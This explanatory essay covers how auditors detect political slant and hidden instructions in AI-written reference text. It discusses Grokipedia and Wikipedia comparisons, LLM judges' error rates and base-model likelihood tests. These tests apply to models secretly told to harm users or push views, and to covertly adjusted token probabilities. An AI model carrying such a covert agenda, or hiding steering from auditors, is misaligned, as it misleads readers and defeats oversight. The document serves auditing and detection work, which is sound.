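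They found no sign that Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk had supported. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The test included so few politicians that it could have missed a modest effect.

The main weakness is that the classifier can't distinguish describing a politician's position from endorsing it. DeWine may well be a longstanding opponent of abortion. A biography that mentions political positions more often would look more partisan even if it reported them fairly. Extra length doesn't explain the result, since the slope was still about twice as steep in the third of pairs closest in length.

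### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample | Measure | Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and Mantzarlis | 883,858 articles | Similarity, reliability of sources | More unreliable sources, mainly in rewritten articles |
| Yasseri and Mohammadi | 17,790 of the most-edited subjects | Similarity, politics of cited news outlets | Further right in rewritten articles, but still left-leaning |
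| Hadad and colleagues | 395 openings | Praise and conflict | More praise in US politics, otherwise similar |
| Eibl and colleagues | 6 contested topics | Left or right lean of sentences | Further right, but mostly left-leaning |
| *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* | 1,394 politicians worldwide | Bias for or against the subject | Kinder to the economic right, harsher on social liberals |
| Koch and Posztos | 1,614 US politicians | Which side the author seems to support | Republicans further right, Democrats unchanged on average |

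The last two rows, in which articles on liberals are harsher but also sound more liberal, may be compatible because their measures and samples differ. Criticism of a strongly liberal politician's record can include a long description of liberal policies, which the classifier may treat as support. One sample covers cabinet members worldwide and assigns them their party's views, while the other covers Americans and uses their own votes.

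Sampling also explains why some studies find hardly any slant. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, including athletes and musicians, the average shift was only 0.002. An auditor who sampled articles at random could easily conclude that Grokipedia has no slant, because most of its subjects aren't political and Grok copied many of the articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources as Wikipedia, while Yasseri and Mohammadi found that it has fewer references per 1,000 words (21, compared with Wikipedia's 35). Both findings can be true, because a longer article can have more references in total but fewer per word. The most-edited Wikipedia pages are also unusually long and well referenced, which leaves Grok less to add.

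Finally, Grokipedia's text changes over time, so results from 2025 may not hold for the current version. The average length of the politicians' articles fell from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. The slant in US biographies has been more stable. It was 0.126 for Republicans in February 2026 and 0.125 for the same people in November, despite an apparent mass rewrite in March.

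### Choosing a baseline

Each of these results measures a difference between Grokipedia and Wikipedia, so we can't tell from them which is closer to neutral. If reliable news coverage of a set of subjects is on average 25% to the left, then Grokipedia's sources are in proportion and Wikipedia's lean too far left. If it is 31% to the left, then Wikipedia's sources are in proportion and Grokipedia's lean too far right. Zero isn't the neutral point either, because Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy requires proportion to the reliable sources, not an equal number from each side.

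Wikipedia has measurable slants of its own. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu found in 2012 that its early articles on US politics were slanted and that the slant had weakened over time. In 2018 they compared it with *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and found that Wikipedia leaned more towards Democratic views, although articles with more revisions were less biased. A 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, found that Wikipedia had a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. This is consistent with the study with four judges, in which Wikipedia described socially liberal politicians more favourably.

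An omission on Wikipedia can also make the text compared with it look slanted. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, but also no criticism of his work. If a rival encyclopedia added fair criticism, a comparison would show a negative shift.

The right baseline depends on the question. Wikipedia is the natural choice for finding out what Grok changed, because it supplied much of the original text. To judge whether an article is neutral, an auditor needs a source outside both encyclopedias, such as a list of important facts from independent sources or an article by experts. A score based on votes is also independent of both, but it doesn't settle whether Grokipedia is neutral, because Grokipedia's steeper slope may mean that it exaggerates politicians' views or that Wikipedia plays them down.

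None of these baselines separates the effect of xAI's instructions from that of Grok's latent bias. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that other models might write biographies the same way. An auditor could test this by having a different model rewrite the same Wikipedia pages under a neutral instruction, much as LLMpedia used a neutral persona. If those versions also stretched the spectrum, a tendency shared by language models would be a more likely cause than xAI's instructions.

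### How each site handles corrections

Wikipedia's contributors can change most pages directly and undo each other's changes. The history of every page and the arguments about it are public, so an auditor can see which account added a sentence and when. People may not edit articles about themselves, which is why Adair did not edit his.

On Grokipedia, readers highlight a passage and suggest a change, and Grok decides whether to accept it. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes, according to data from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism that DiResta and Robertson cite. Grok itself made 57.8% of all requests in their sample, and 13 users submitted 42.6% of the human requests. Some of a page's slant may therefore come from a few persistent readers and not from xAI. The system also seems better suited to correcting errors than omissions, since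 there is no passage to highlight when a fact is missing.

DiResta and Robertson found that the reviews had stopped around 24 April 2026 without announcement. The 34,519 pages they examined had 13,002 suggestions still waiting. SpaceX went public on 12 June, but its page did not mention the listing, even though several readers had suggested adding it. None of the about 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed.

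They also found errors in the log of past decisions. The rewrite in March had removed many of the passages that suggestions were attached to, and the software then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten early edits to the page on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, even though the article seems to include them. An auditor who trusted the log would conclude that Grok had refused these changes.

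Reviews have since resumed. On 30 September 2026, Монахова reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* that Grok had checked the pages on Barack Obama and Musk, and CHIP Online reported in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) that it was processing readers' suggestions again. Grokipedia had released version 0.3, with a redesigned page for live edits, by 1 October, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). Koch and Posztos's November statement that Grokipedia hasn't reviewed edits since April is therefore out of date.

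The articles still needed correction in early November. Adair counted 32 errors in the one about his career, and a second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. The site displays readers' requests and whether Grok approved them, but it has no full edit history like Wikipedia's. Anyone auditing Grokipedia should save dated copies of the articles, because the site's log may not preserve earlier versions.

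## Checking a single text for slant

Comparing two encyclopedias requires matching articles and works best when averaged over hundreds of subjects. An editor often has only one article, no access to the model that wrote it, and no comparable entry elsewhere. The editor can still look for slant by comparing the article with facts and views from independent sources.

In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) use "due weight" to mean coverage in proportion to the reliable sources. They consider it as important as tone but often much harder to assess. Most quantitative research measures only tone, partly because researchers can judge it from the article alone. The two Harnwick entries have the same tone, so most of the steps below concern due weight.

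### A checklist for one article

1. List the article's claims one at a time, including any that it only implies. Entries A and B each contain a definition of the congestion charge and four facts. "Since its introduction, traffic has fallen" also hints that the charge caused the fall.

2. Check each claim against a source that the article doesn't cite. Both entries have a claim precision of 100%, so any slant must lie elsewhere.

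3. List the significant facts and views from independent sources, and note how many sources report each one. Ideally, someone who hasn't read the article should do this, because reading it first can influence what seems important. Partisan sources can be useful here. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a government source may give only the official view and still be a reliable guide to what that view is. Similarly, Harnwick's shopkeepers have an interest in the outcome, but their association's count of shop visits may be accurate.

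4. Mark what is missing, and look for innocent reasons. A fact may be newer than the article, or the encyclopedia may cover it on another page. Wikipedia's editors sometimes move a controversy to its own article in order to treat it more thoroughly.

5. Examine attribution. An article in which the city "found" something and the shopkeepers "claimed" something treats them unequally, unless the evidence for one is better. Neither Harnwick entry attributes anything to anyone.

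6. Examine order and space. Both entries put their one unwelcome fact last. Entry A has 17 words on favourable facts and 6 on unfavourable ones. Entry B has 5 and 29, so by this measure it is the more lopsided of the two.

7. Examine the wording last, and compare it with the wording in the sources. Johnson and colleagues note that calling someone a dictator may be biased in one context and accurately reflect reliable sources in another. Neither entry contains a loaded word.

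### A balance score and its limits

An editor can summarise the choice of facts in one number. If an article includes f facts in its subject's favour and u facts against it, then:

Balance = (f − u) / (f + u)

The score runs from −1, when every fact is unfavourable, to +1, when every fact is favourable. Entry A has three favourable facts and one unfavourable one, so it scores (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5. Entry B scores −0.5. Unlike the selection score that Giannouris and colleagues used, this one doesn't require a list of all the available facts, so it is quicker to calculate but doesn't account for facts the article left out.

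It also gives every fact the same weight, and zero isn't necessarily the ideal. Suppose the editor finds ten independent reports on the Harnwick charge, which mention the six facts as follows.

| Fact | Direction | Reports that mention it | Position in Entry A | Position in Entry B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic down 12% | Favourable | 10 | 1st | 4th |
| Nitrogen dioxide down 8% | Favourable | 9 | 2nd | Missing |
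| Poorer drivers pay a larger share of income | Unfavourable | 7 | Missing | 1st |
| Buses 6% faster | Favourable | 6 | 3rd | Missing |
| Shop visits down 3% | Unfavourable | 3 | 4th | 3rd |
| Collection takes 30% of revenue | Unfavourable | 2 | Missing | 2nd |

Of the four most widely reported facts, three are favourable and one is unfavourable, so an entry containing those four would score +0.5. An entry with two from each side would score zero but give the criticism more weight than the reports do. Entry A also scores +0.5, but its selection is poor because it leaves out the criticism that seven reports mention and includes one that only three mention. The editor can see this from the list of missing facts but not from the score.

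Counting reports is a crude way to measure importance. Nine of the ten might repeat the same press release, and one thorough evaluation could deserve more weight than all nine. People may also disagree about which facts are favourable. For example, a fall in shop visits matters less if the same people now shop in the suburbs. In an entry with only four facts, replacing one with a fact from the other side changes the score by 0.5, so small differences in score mean little.

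A set of articles can be slanted even when each one is balanced, and a checklist for a single article can't reveal that slant. Johnson and colleagues give the example of an encyclopedia with fair individual articles that covers notable negative events for only one side of a controversy.

### Finding omissions automatically

Software can check claims and count words, but an omission leaves nothing in the text to inspect. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, get around this by altering the source instead. Their method takes a fact from the source, such as "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well", and changes it to "nearly two thirds". A language model then calculates how probable the same summary is with each version of the source. If S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered one and ℓ the average log probability of the summary's tokens,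 then:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A summary that mentions the three quarters becomes less probable when the source changes, so Δ is large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be close to zero. The model that calculates Δ doesn't have to be the one that wrote the summary, so an outside auditor could use the method.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries in which one version included a particular fact and the other left it out. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random summary with an omission as more suspicious than a random summary without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With one altered version per fact, the four scoring models reached 0.71 to 0.78. Averaging over up to three altered versions raised this to 0.76 to 0.83. The best of the other methods, which checked whether the summary implied the fact, reached 0.64.

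Much of the signal seems to come from wording rather than meaning. When the researchers rephrased a fact without changing its meaning, the summary's probability often changed too. After they subtracted this effect, the scores with one altered version fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. The auditor also has to supply the source and name the fact, so step 3 remains manual. Once the auditor has listed the facts, a person can usually see whether a short article includes each one, so the method is mainly useful for large collections.

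Automated checks of news previews also need a fuller text for comparison. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests whether models can detect misleading omissions in a preview by comparing it with the full article. Most of these omissions were of local details, such as background, and did not reframe the whole story. A model with 8 billion parameters that was trained for the task did at least as well as a general model with 235 billion, so training may matter more here than size.

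An editor who has no fuller text to compare against might ask a model to write its own neutral version and use that as the standard. *Clash of Languages* (2026) had 11 models write passages for each side of 14 topics, along with neutral ones, in response to prompts in 16 languages, and measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. On every topic, their position changed with the language of the prompt. A model's neutral version is therefore not a fixed standard, and it needs to be checked for slant too.

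### How often is a flag right?

Many automated checks simply give a text to a classifier or an LLM judge and ask whether it is biased or manipulative. The usefulness of the answer depends on three quantities. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of steered texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that it flags. Prevalence, written π, is the share of all the texts that are steered. Together they determine precision, the share of flags that are right:

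Precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

Despite the similar name, this measures a detector's flags, whereas claim precision measures an article's claims.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, estimated the two error rates for ten categories of "hidden intention". They use this term for a covert agenda in a model's output that can manipulate what users believe or do. One category is political manipulation, in which a text supports an ideology while appearing neutral. Others include covert advertising, invented consensus, unjustified claims of expertise, emotional pressure and unsafe computer code. The test set had about 4,000 replies from language models, half of them manipulated.

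The researchers first trained classifiers on embeddings of the replies. When a manipulation appeared in a context absent from the training data, the classifiers' F1 score fell below 0.15 for several categories. (F1 combines precision and true positive rate, and 1 is perfect.) The classifiers also flagged harmless replies that merely shared vocabulary or style with manipulative ones.

LLM judges did better, especially when their instructions described the manipulation to look for. Ten models were 76% to 89% accurate with such a description, and 55% to 80% accurate with only a general instruction to look for manipulation. An auditor of an unfamiliar system can usually give only the general instruction, because they don't know what the operator might want.

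Under the general instruction, some models flagged too few replies and others too many. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulated replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but wrongly flagged 66%. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10%. When GPT-5.4 received the definitions of all ten categories at once, it missed fewer manipulated replies (18%) but wrongly flagged more clean ones (21%).

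A false positive rate of 10% is a serious problem when steering is rare. Suppose a collection of 10,000 articles contains 100 steered ones. At its error rates, GPT-5.4 would flag 73 of the steered articles, miss the other 27, and flag 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 7% of its 1,063 flags would be right. If half the articles were steered, as in the test, 88% of the flags would be right. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for half the flags to be right in the collection with 100 steered articles.

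For a single article, a flag multiplies the odds of steering by the judge's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate, or 0.73/0.10 = 7.3. If an editor knows only that 1% of such articles are steered, a flag raises the probability to about 7%. If the editor has already found serious omissions with the checklist and puts the probability at 30%, a flag raises it to about 76%. This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to whatever made the editor suspicious. A judge is therefore more useful for a second opinion on a suspicious article than for searching a large archive.

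The results behind these averages differ widely by category. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for the six categories most relevant to reference-style text. "Told" means the instructions described the category, and "untold" means they asked about manipulation in general.

| Category | Clean texts flagged, told | Clean texts flagged, untold | Manipulated texts missed, told | Manipulated texts missed, untold |
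|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | 0.6% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Commercial manipulation | 17.5% | 26.5% | 51.0% | 13.5% |
| Invented consensus | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 7.0% |
| Unjustified authority | 0% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Disinformation and bias | 23.0% | 1.5% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Strategic vagueness | 0% | 0% | 52.9% | 99.5% |

For political manipulation, a specific description greatly reduced false positives. If 100 of 10,000 articles were steered, about 63% of the flags would be correct, compared with 9% under the general instruction. But the 0.6% false positive rate must come from a single false flag among about 180 clean texts, so the true rate could easily be 3%, in which case only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. A specific description also doesn't always help, since it made GPT-5.4 miss far more commercial manipulation and wrongly flag far more clean texts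 as disinformation.

The result for strategic vagueness may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues give an example from a model in public use. Asked whether capital punishment deters crime, the model wrote that some studies have found a deterrent effect, others no correlation and others an increase in crime. The researchers call this evasive. But an encyclopedia might reasonably include a similar passage, because Wikipedia's policy is to describe disputes instead of settling them. To decide whether the answer is evasive, an editor would have to know which of those studies are sound.

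The figures probably overestimate how well a judge would detect covert steering in an encyclopedia. The test used overt manipulation confined to single replies, which the researchers describe as a best case for detection. Entry A is much subtler. Harnwick is invented, so a judge that sees only Entry A has no way to learn that poorer drivers pay a larger share of their income. For a real city, that fact might be in the judge's training data or turn up in a search, but using it would go beyond reading the text to step 3 of the checklist.

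### Applying Wikipedia's neutrality rules

Wikipedia offers a more relevant test, because its editors have corrected many thousands of sentences they considered biased. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on a balanced sample of 300 edits, comprising biased versions and editors' neutral rewrites. The best accuracy was 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT 3.5 called too many edits biased and Mistral-Medium too few, even though both saw the same edits and instructions. The models' explanations suggested that they relied on simple cues such as highly subjective adjectives.

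More recent models have improved only slightly on the same collection of edits. Ahamed, Wang and Matthews (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Bias Detection on Wikipedia*, tested three Claude models on 400 sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 69% accuracy when given a detailed explanation of the policy. It missed 31.8% of the biased sentences and flagged 30.2% of the neutral ones. At that rate, an article with 20 neutral sentences would receive about six false flags. With no policy in its instructions, the same model called 378 of the 400 sentences neutral and was 51.75% accurate. Newer models may do better.

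The data may also partly explain the low accuracy. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a related collection and reached 73% on English sentences but only 58% on paragraphs. They found that many edits made in the name of neutrality, especially on politics and history, were factual corrections with no consistent cue in the wording. If so, even an expert editor who saw only the text could not match all the labels.

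Older tools have other weaknesses. According to Johnson and colleagues, sentiment analysis usually can't distinguish a neutral account of someone's death from negative language about a neutral subject. Lists of partisan phrases can detect some slant that contains no emotional language, but in one study, 60% of Wikipedia's articles on US politics contained none of the phrases. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia's edits suit Wikipedia's style and may flag another publication's style as bias.

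Despite these limits, a wording check can help editors. According to a project page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the organisation's task tracker, Wikimedia's Tone model highlights sentences with promotional or other non-neutral language so that newer volunteers can improve them. The model works in 17 languages, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request* includes a request to test its precision before the tool expands to others. Wrongly flagging a sentence does little harm here, because a person reads it and decides what to change.

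These tests all concern wording. Ashkinaze and colleagues chose biased language because models can assess it without outside information. They did not test whether an article covers views in proportion, so a model that scored 100% would still flag neither Harnwick entry.

Having a model rewrite the text doesn't replace the checklist either. In the same study, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many other changes. Crowdworkers who didn't know who had written each rewrite rated the model's as more neutral 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that better grammar and style may have influenced these ratings. If so, polishing an article's prose could make it seem more neutral without restoring any missing facts.

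### Why detecting machine authorship doesn't detect slant

Some editors run suspicious text through software that estimates whether a language model wrote it. This software is unreliable on the kind of text that Wikipedia's editors produce with AI. Quaremba and colleagues tested four widely used detectors on English text from GPT-4o. All four were more than 93% accurate on articles written from a simple request for a Wikipedia article. On realistic editing tasks, such as adding a paragraph or summarising an article, accuracy fell to between 47% and 73%. Detectors trained for a particular task did better, averaging about 80% to 92% on most tasks, but only about 65% on single sentences that a model had edited for neutrality.

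Even a perfect authorship detector wouldn't measure slant. In the neutrality task, a model rewrites a biased human-written sentence to follow Wikipedia's policy. If the rewrite succeeds, the detector would flag the less slanted version because a machine wrote it. Conversely, a press officer at Harnwick's city hall could have written Entry A without AI. The detector would correctly report a human author, but the entry would still leave out poorer drivers.

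Authorship can still help an editor decide what to check first. On Grokipedia, sources shifted mostly in the articles that Grok had rewritten, not those it had copied. Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) also said that text from language models is often too positive or promotional. An editor with limited time could therefore start with machine-written pages, but would need the same seven steps to tell whether any of them is slanted.

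## Inferring a hidden instruction and tracing its source

An editor who finds a slant in an article can rarely tell from that article alone what caused it. Under the assumptions in the first section, an entry with Entry A's mix of facts was about three times as likely with the steering instruction as without it. An entry with two facts from each side was about 0.61 times as likely (37% with the instruction, 60% without).

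These ratios multiply across entries if the entries are independent apart from the instruction. Suppose the same publisher has ten entries, each on a similar policy. Six have three favourable facts and one unfavourable fact, and four have two of each. The set is 3⁶ × 0.61⁴, or about 100, times as likely with the instruction as without it. If one press release supplied the facts for all ten, they would give the editor little more evidence than a single entry.

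Real articles don't come with probabilities like these, but a language model can calculate how probable any text is.

### Scoring texts under suspected instructions

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used this to test which of several suspected instructions lay behind a set of answers. The method, persona-header likelihood evaluation, relies on a base model. This is a model that has learned to predict text but that developers have not yet trained to act as an assistant. It has five steps:

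1. Write a one-paragraph description of an assistant that follows each suspected instruction. For example, one might describe an assistant that loves owls and another an assistant that loves trains.

2. Put one description at the top of a plain-text transcript, followed by a question and the answer that the audited system gave.

3. Use the base model to calculate the probability of that answer, token by token, with the product formula from the first section. The base model doesn't write anything or give an opinion.

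4. Do the same with the other description and subtract the logarithms. If x is the answer, q the question, and A and B the two descriptions, the log-likelihood ratio is:

 Λ(x) = log P(x | A, q) − log P(x | B, q)

 A positive result favours A and a negative one favours B.

5. Add up the ratios for answers to many different questions. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, as in the example of the ten entries.

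In one example, a student asked how to handle a group member who had done very little work. A model with a secret instruction to wish the user harm advised a private talk and a fair division of the work. A model with a secret instruction to seek the user's friendship advised a polite discussion with the team. The first answer scored +0.7, which means the base model assigned it about twice the probability under the harmful description as under the friendly one. The second scored −1.4, which means it was about four times as probable under the friendly description. Amram read many such answers and found it very hard to see any intention in them.

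### What 30 answers revealed

Amram reports the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots a test's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is also the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, as Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024) explain in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*. Karkehabadi and colleagues used this probability to score their test for omissions. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and anything lower means the test tends to rank the groups the wrong way round.

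In the first experiment, Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, continued number sequences after an instruction to love either owls or trains. The sequences have no visible connection to any preference. In the experiment on hidden harm, the same model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Its instruction described a secret wish to harm the user but told it to behave helpfully. Amram then removed every answer that contained a suspicious word or that an LLM judge found harmful or odd, which left about 1,000 answers.

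For comparison, Amram showed the real instructions to two assistant models, GPT-4.1 and the Olmo model that had written the texts, and asked which instruction had produced each text.

| Instructions to tell apart | One text | 10 texts | 30 texts | GPT-4.1 when asked, 30 texts | Olmo when asked, 30 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains (numbers) | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
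| Secretly harmful or no instruction (answers) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles (answers) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The base model also separated the secretly harmful answers from the secretly friendly ones, so it was detecting more than the existence of a secret. Its AUC was 0.88 for 30 answers, compared with 0.64 for the better of the two models that were asked. But descriptions of animal lovers barely separated the harmful answers from those written without an instruction.

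A harder test offered six possible instructions. The base model picked the right one 50% of the time when given ten answers and 56% when given thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The models that were asked to identify the instruction did no better than guessing.

### Why adding up weak evidence works

The improvement from 0.62 to 0.96 is about what theory predicts. If the scores in two groups have normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, then Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki give the AUC as:

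AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. An AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a distance of 0.305.

Now add the scores of k independent answers. The gap between the means becomes k times as large. The variances also grow k times, so the standard deviations grow only √k times. The distance therefore grows by k/√k, which is √k:

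- For 10 answers, 0.305 × √10 = 0.97, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Amram measured 0.84.
- For 30 answers, 0.305 × √30 = 1.67, which gives an AUC of 0.95. Amram measured 0.96.

Adding scores also magnifies consistent errors, so more texts help only if the test's AUC for a single text is above 0.5. If the AUC is 0.45 for one answer, the same formula gives 0.25 for thirty. This happened when Amram asked Olmo to tell number sequences written by a model told to love owls from those written without an instruction. Olmo's AUC for 30 sequences was 0.02, so it almost always ranked them the wrong way round.

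### Limits of the method

An auditor has to guess the suspected instructions, and vague guesses work poorly. When Amram described an assistant only as having "a hidden intention", the base model separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.95. But it also flagged the owl lover, whose instruction contained no secret, so the vague description seems mostly to detect that the model had some instruction. A description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant also works poorly, because the base model assigns almost any assistant's answer its highest probability under that description. Including "a neutral encyclopedia" among the candidate descriptions might cause the same problem.

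For the owl and eagle lovers, the signal in ordinary text may have come from word choice or style. When their instructions also barred them from mentioning the animal, the AUC for 30 answers was only 0.56. Owl lovers and train lovers remained distinguishable, with an AUC of 0.80. Weaker versions of the owl and train instructions left weaker traces, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.77.

The scores are larger than the evidence justifies. Typically, a log-likelihood ratio had to be multiplied by about 0.3 to reflect the actual strength of the evidence. A score of 3 looks like odds of 20 to 1, but this correction reduces it to 0.9, or about 2.5 to 1. Some sums were also offset in one direction, so even the sign could be misleading. Amram could correct most of this by having the audited model write answers under each suspected instruction and scoring them. Corrections from another model or another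 pair of instructions didn't work.

All the models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Auditors usually can't get a commercial model's base model, but a different base model may work instead. A base model from the Qwen family separated Olmo's secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.82. Qwen's assistant model reached only 0.61, even with the exact instructions.

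Nobody has shown that the method works on political slant in encyclopedia articles. An auditor could try it on thirty of a publisher's entries about transport policy, using one description of an encyclopedia that favours charging drivers and one of an encyclopedia that opposes it. But these articles would be longer than Amram's two- or three-sentence answers, and their slant might depend on which facts the retrieved documents contained. Until someone tests the method on articles with known instructions, a high score would only be a reason to investigate.

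### Detecting a change without guessing its content

An auditor with no particular suspicion can instead check whether a system's answers have changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked a model the same general questions several times before and after a change to its system prompt. They turned every answer into an embedding, averaged each batch, and measured how similar the two averages were. They then shuffled the answers to each question between the batches many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produced batches as dissimilar as the real ones, the test reported a change.

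The test was right in 98% to 100% of comparisons with politically slanted prompts, depending on the model. Some of those prompts instructed the model not to state its beliefs, and the questions did not mention those beliefs. The test was also right in all 50 comparisons that used Grok 4's long public prompt, with and without an added religious outlook.

The test needs a batch of answers from before the change, so it can't detect a slant that was there from the start. It also can't distinguish an important change from a trivial one, since even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. An auditor who ran it every day at the 5% threshold would get about 18 false alarms a year. Auditors can probably best use it to decide when to read the answers closely. Someone who ran it regularly on questions about Musk in February 2025 might have noticed that Grok had stopped using sources critical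 of him.

### Why the text can't show where a slant comes from

Neither method shows which part of the system is responsible. Amram trained new copies of Olmo on the secretly harmful model's filtered answers, then ran them with no instruction. The base model separated their answers from those of control copies with an AUC of 0.94, the same as when the instruction was in the prompt. A high score could therefore come from a prompt or from the weights.

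Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, shows that this problem is general. Besides the weights and the context, a deployed system may include software that adjusts token probabilities as the model writes. If P(w) is the probability that the model gives to token w, the adjusted probability is:

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ × s(w))

Here s(w) scores how much the software favours the token, and λ is the strength of the adjustment. The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula is equivalent to adding λ × s(w) to the model's log-score for the token.

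Suppose a sentence that begins "Since the charge began" is equally likely to continue with "traffic" or "shops". Adding 0.85 to the log-score for "traffic" multiplies its weight by exp(0.85), or 2.34. Its probability rises to 2.34/(2.34 + 1), or about 70%, and the probability of "shops" falls to 30%.

Developers already use the same technique for a harmless purpose, statistical watermarking, which slightly favours certain tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider uses the technique to promote political or commercial views.

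The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q be any set of probabilities that gives no chance to a token that the model itself rules out. Choose the adjustment so that:

λ × s(w) = log(Q(w) / P(w))

The adjusted probability is then P(w) × Q(w)/P(w), which equals Q(w). Suppose a second system's weights produce Q directly, without adjustment. The two systems would write any given text with the same probability, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from any number of texts.

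In the Harnwick example, one system has balanced weights and software that turns 50/50 into 70/30. Another has weights that produce 70/30 on their own. A third could have balanced weights and a system prompt instruction with the same effect. An editor who collected a million articles could measure the 70% very precisely and still not know which system wrote them.

Some explanations are still more plausible than others, despite the proof. When Grok began bringing up South Africa in unrelated replies, the sudden change made a new instruction more likely than retraining, which usually takes much longer. But this argument relied on timing and knowledge of how companies work, and confirmation of the cause came from xAI's own statement.

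### What access would settle the question

To go further, an auditor needs information from inside the system, starting with whatever is still unknown in the inventory of inputs.

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the full context and settings for each article | Which instructions, documents and adjustments were active | Whether the logs are complete |
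| A reference copy of the model | Whether the weights produce the slant by themselves | Which added part is responsible if they don't |
| Published prompts | Which instruction to test | Whether that prompt was running |
| Attestation | Whether the declared system ran | Whether the declared system is fair |

With a reference copy of the model, the auditor can run it without the operator's additions. If it still writes about traffic 70% of the time, the weights are enough to explain the slant. If the rate returns to 50%, something in the operator's system is responsible. The auditor can then add the system prompt, the documents and any probability adjustments one at a time to find out which of them causes the slant.

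This works only if the reference copy is the same model that the service runs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of how to identify models from their output, cites tests that Gao and colleagues ran on 31 commercial services offering Llama models. The output of 11 services was statistically incompatible with the developer's own weights.

Checking a model's identity from text is difficult because honest providers also change the output, often without documenting it. They may use a different temperature, add a default system prompt or discourage repeated words. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for these differences. It measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it, and finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The limit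 on this count comes from running the claimed model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. Without the configurations that discourage repetition, the test would have flagged the model developer's own service.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test never detected it.

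This test is designed to ignore the effects of default system prompts, which it treats as legitimate. It can help confirm which weights a service uses but not whether someone has added a slanted instruction, so passing it is not evidence of neutrality.

Comparing a service's token probabilities with those of a reference copy of the model gives stronger evidence than comparing text, but many services don't provide these probabilities. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that classifiers trained on text could not tell compressed versions of a model from the original; their accuracy was close to 50%.

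Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most promising way to prove what a system ran. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a record of the run, called an attestation. Camargo suggests the record should include digital fingerprints of the weights, the code, the sampling settings and any probability adjustments, along with the time. A fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can confirm that the system they examined is the one that wrote the article. But a slanted instruction has a valid fingerprint too, so someone still has to read it and judge it.

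### When the model adapts to the auditor

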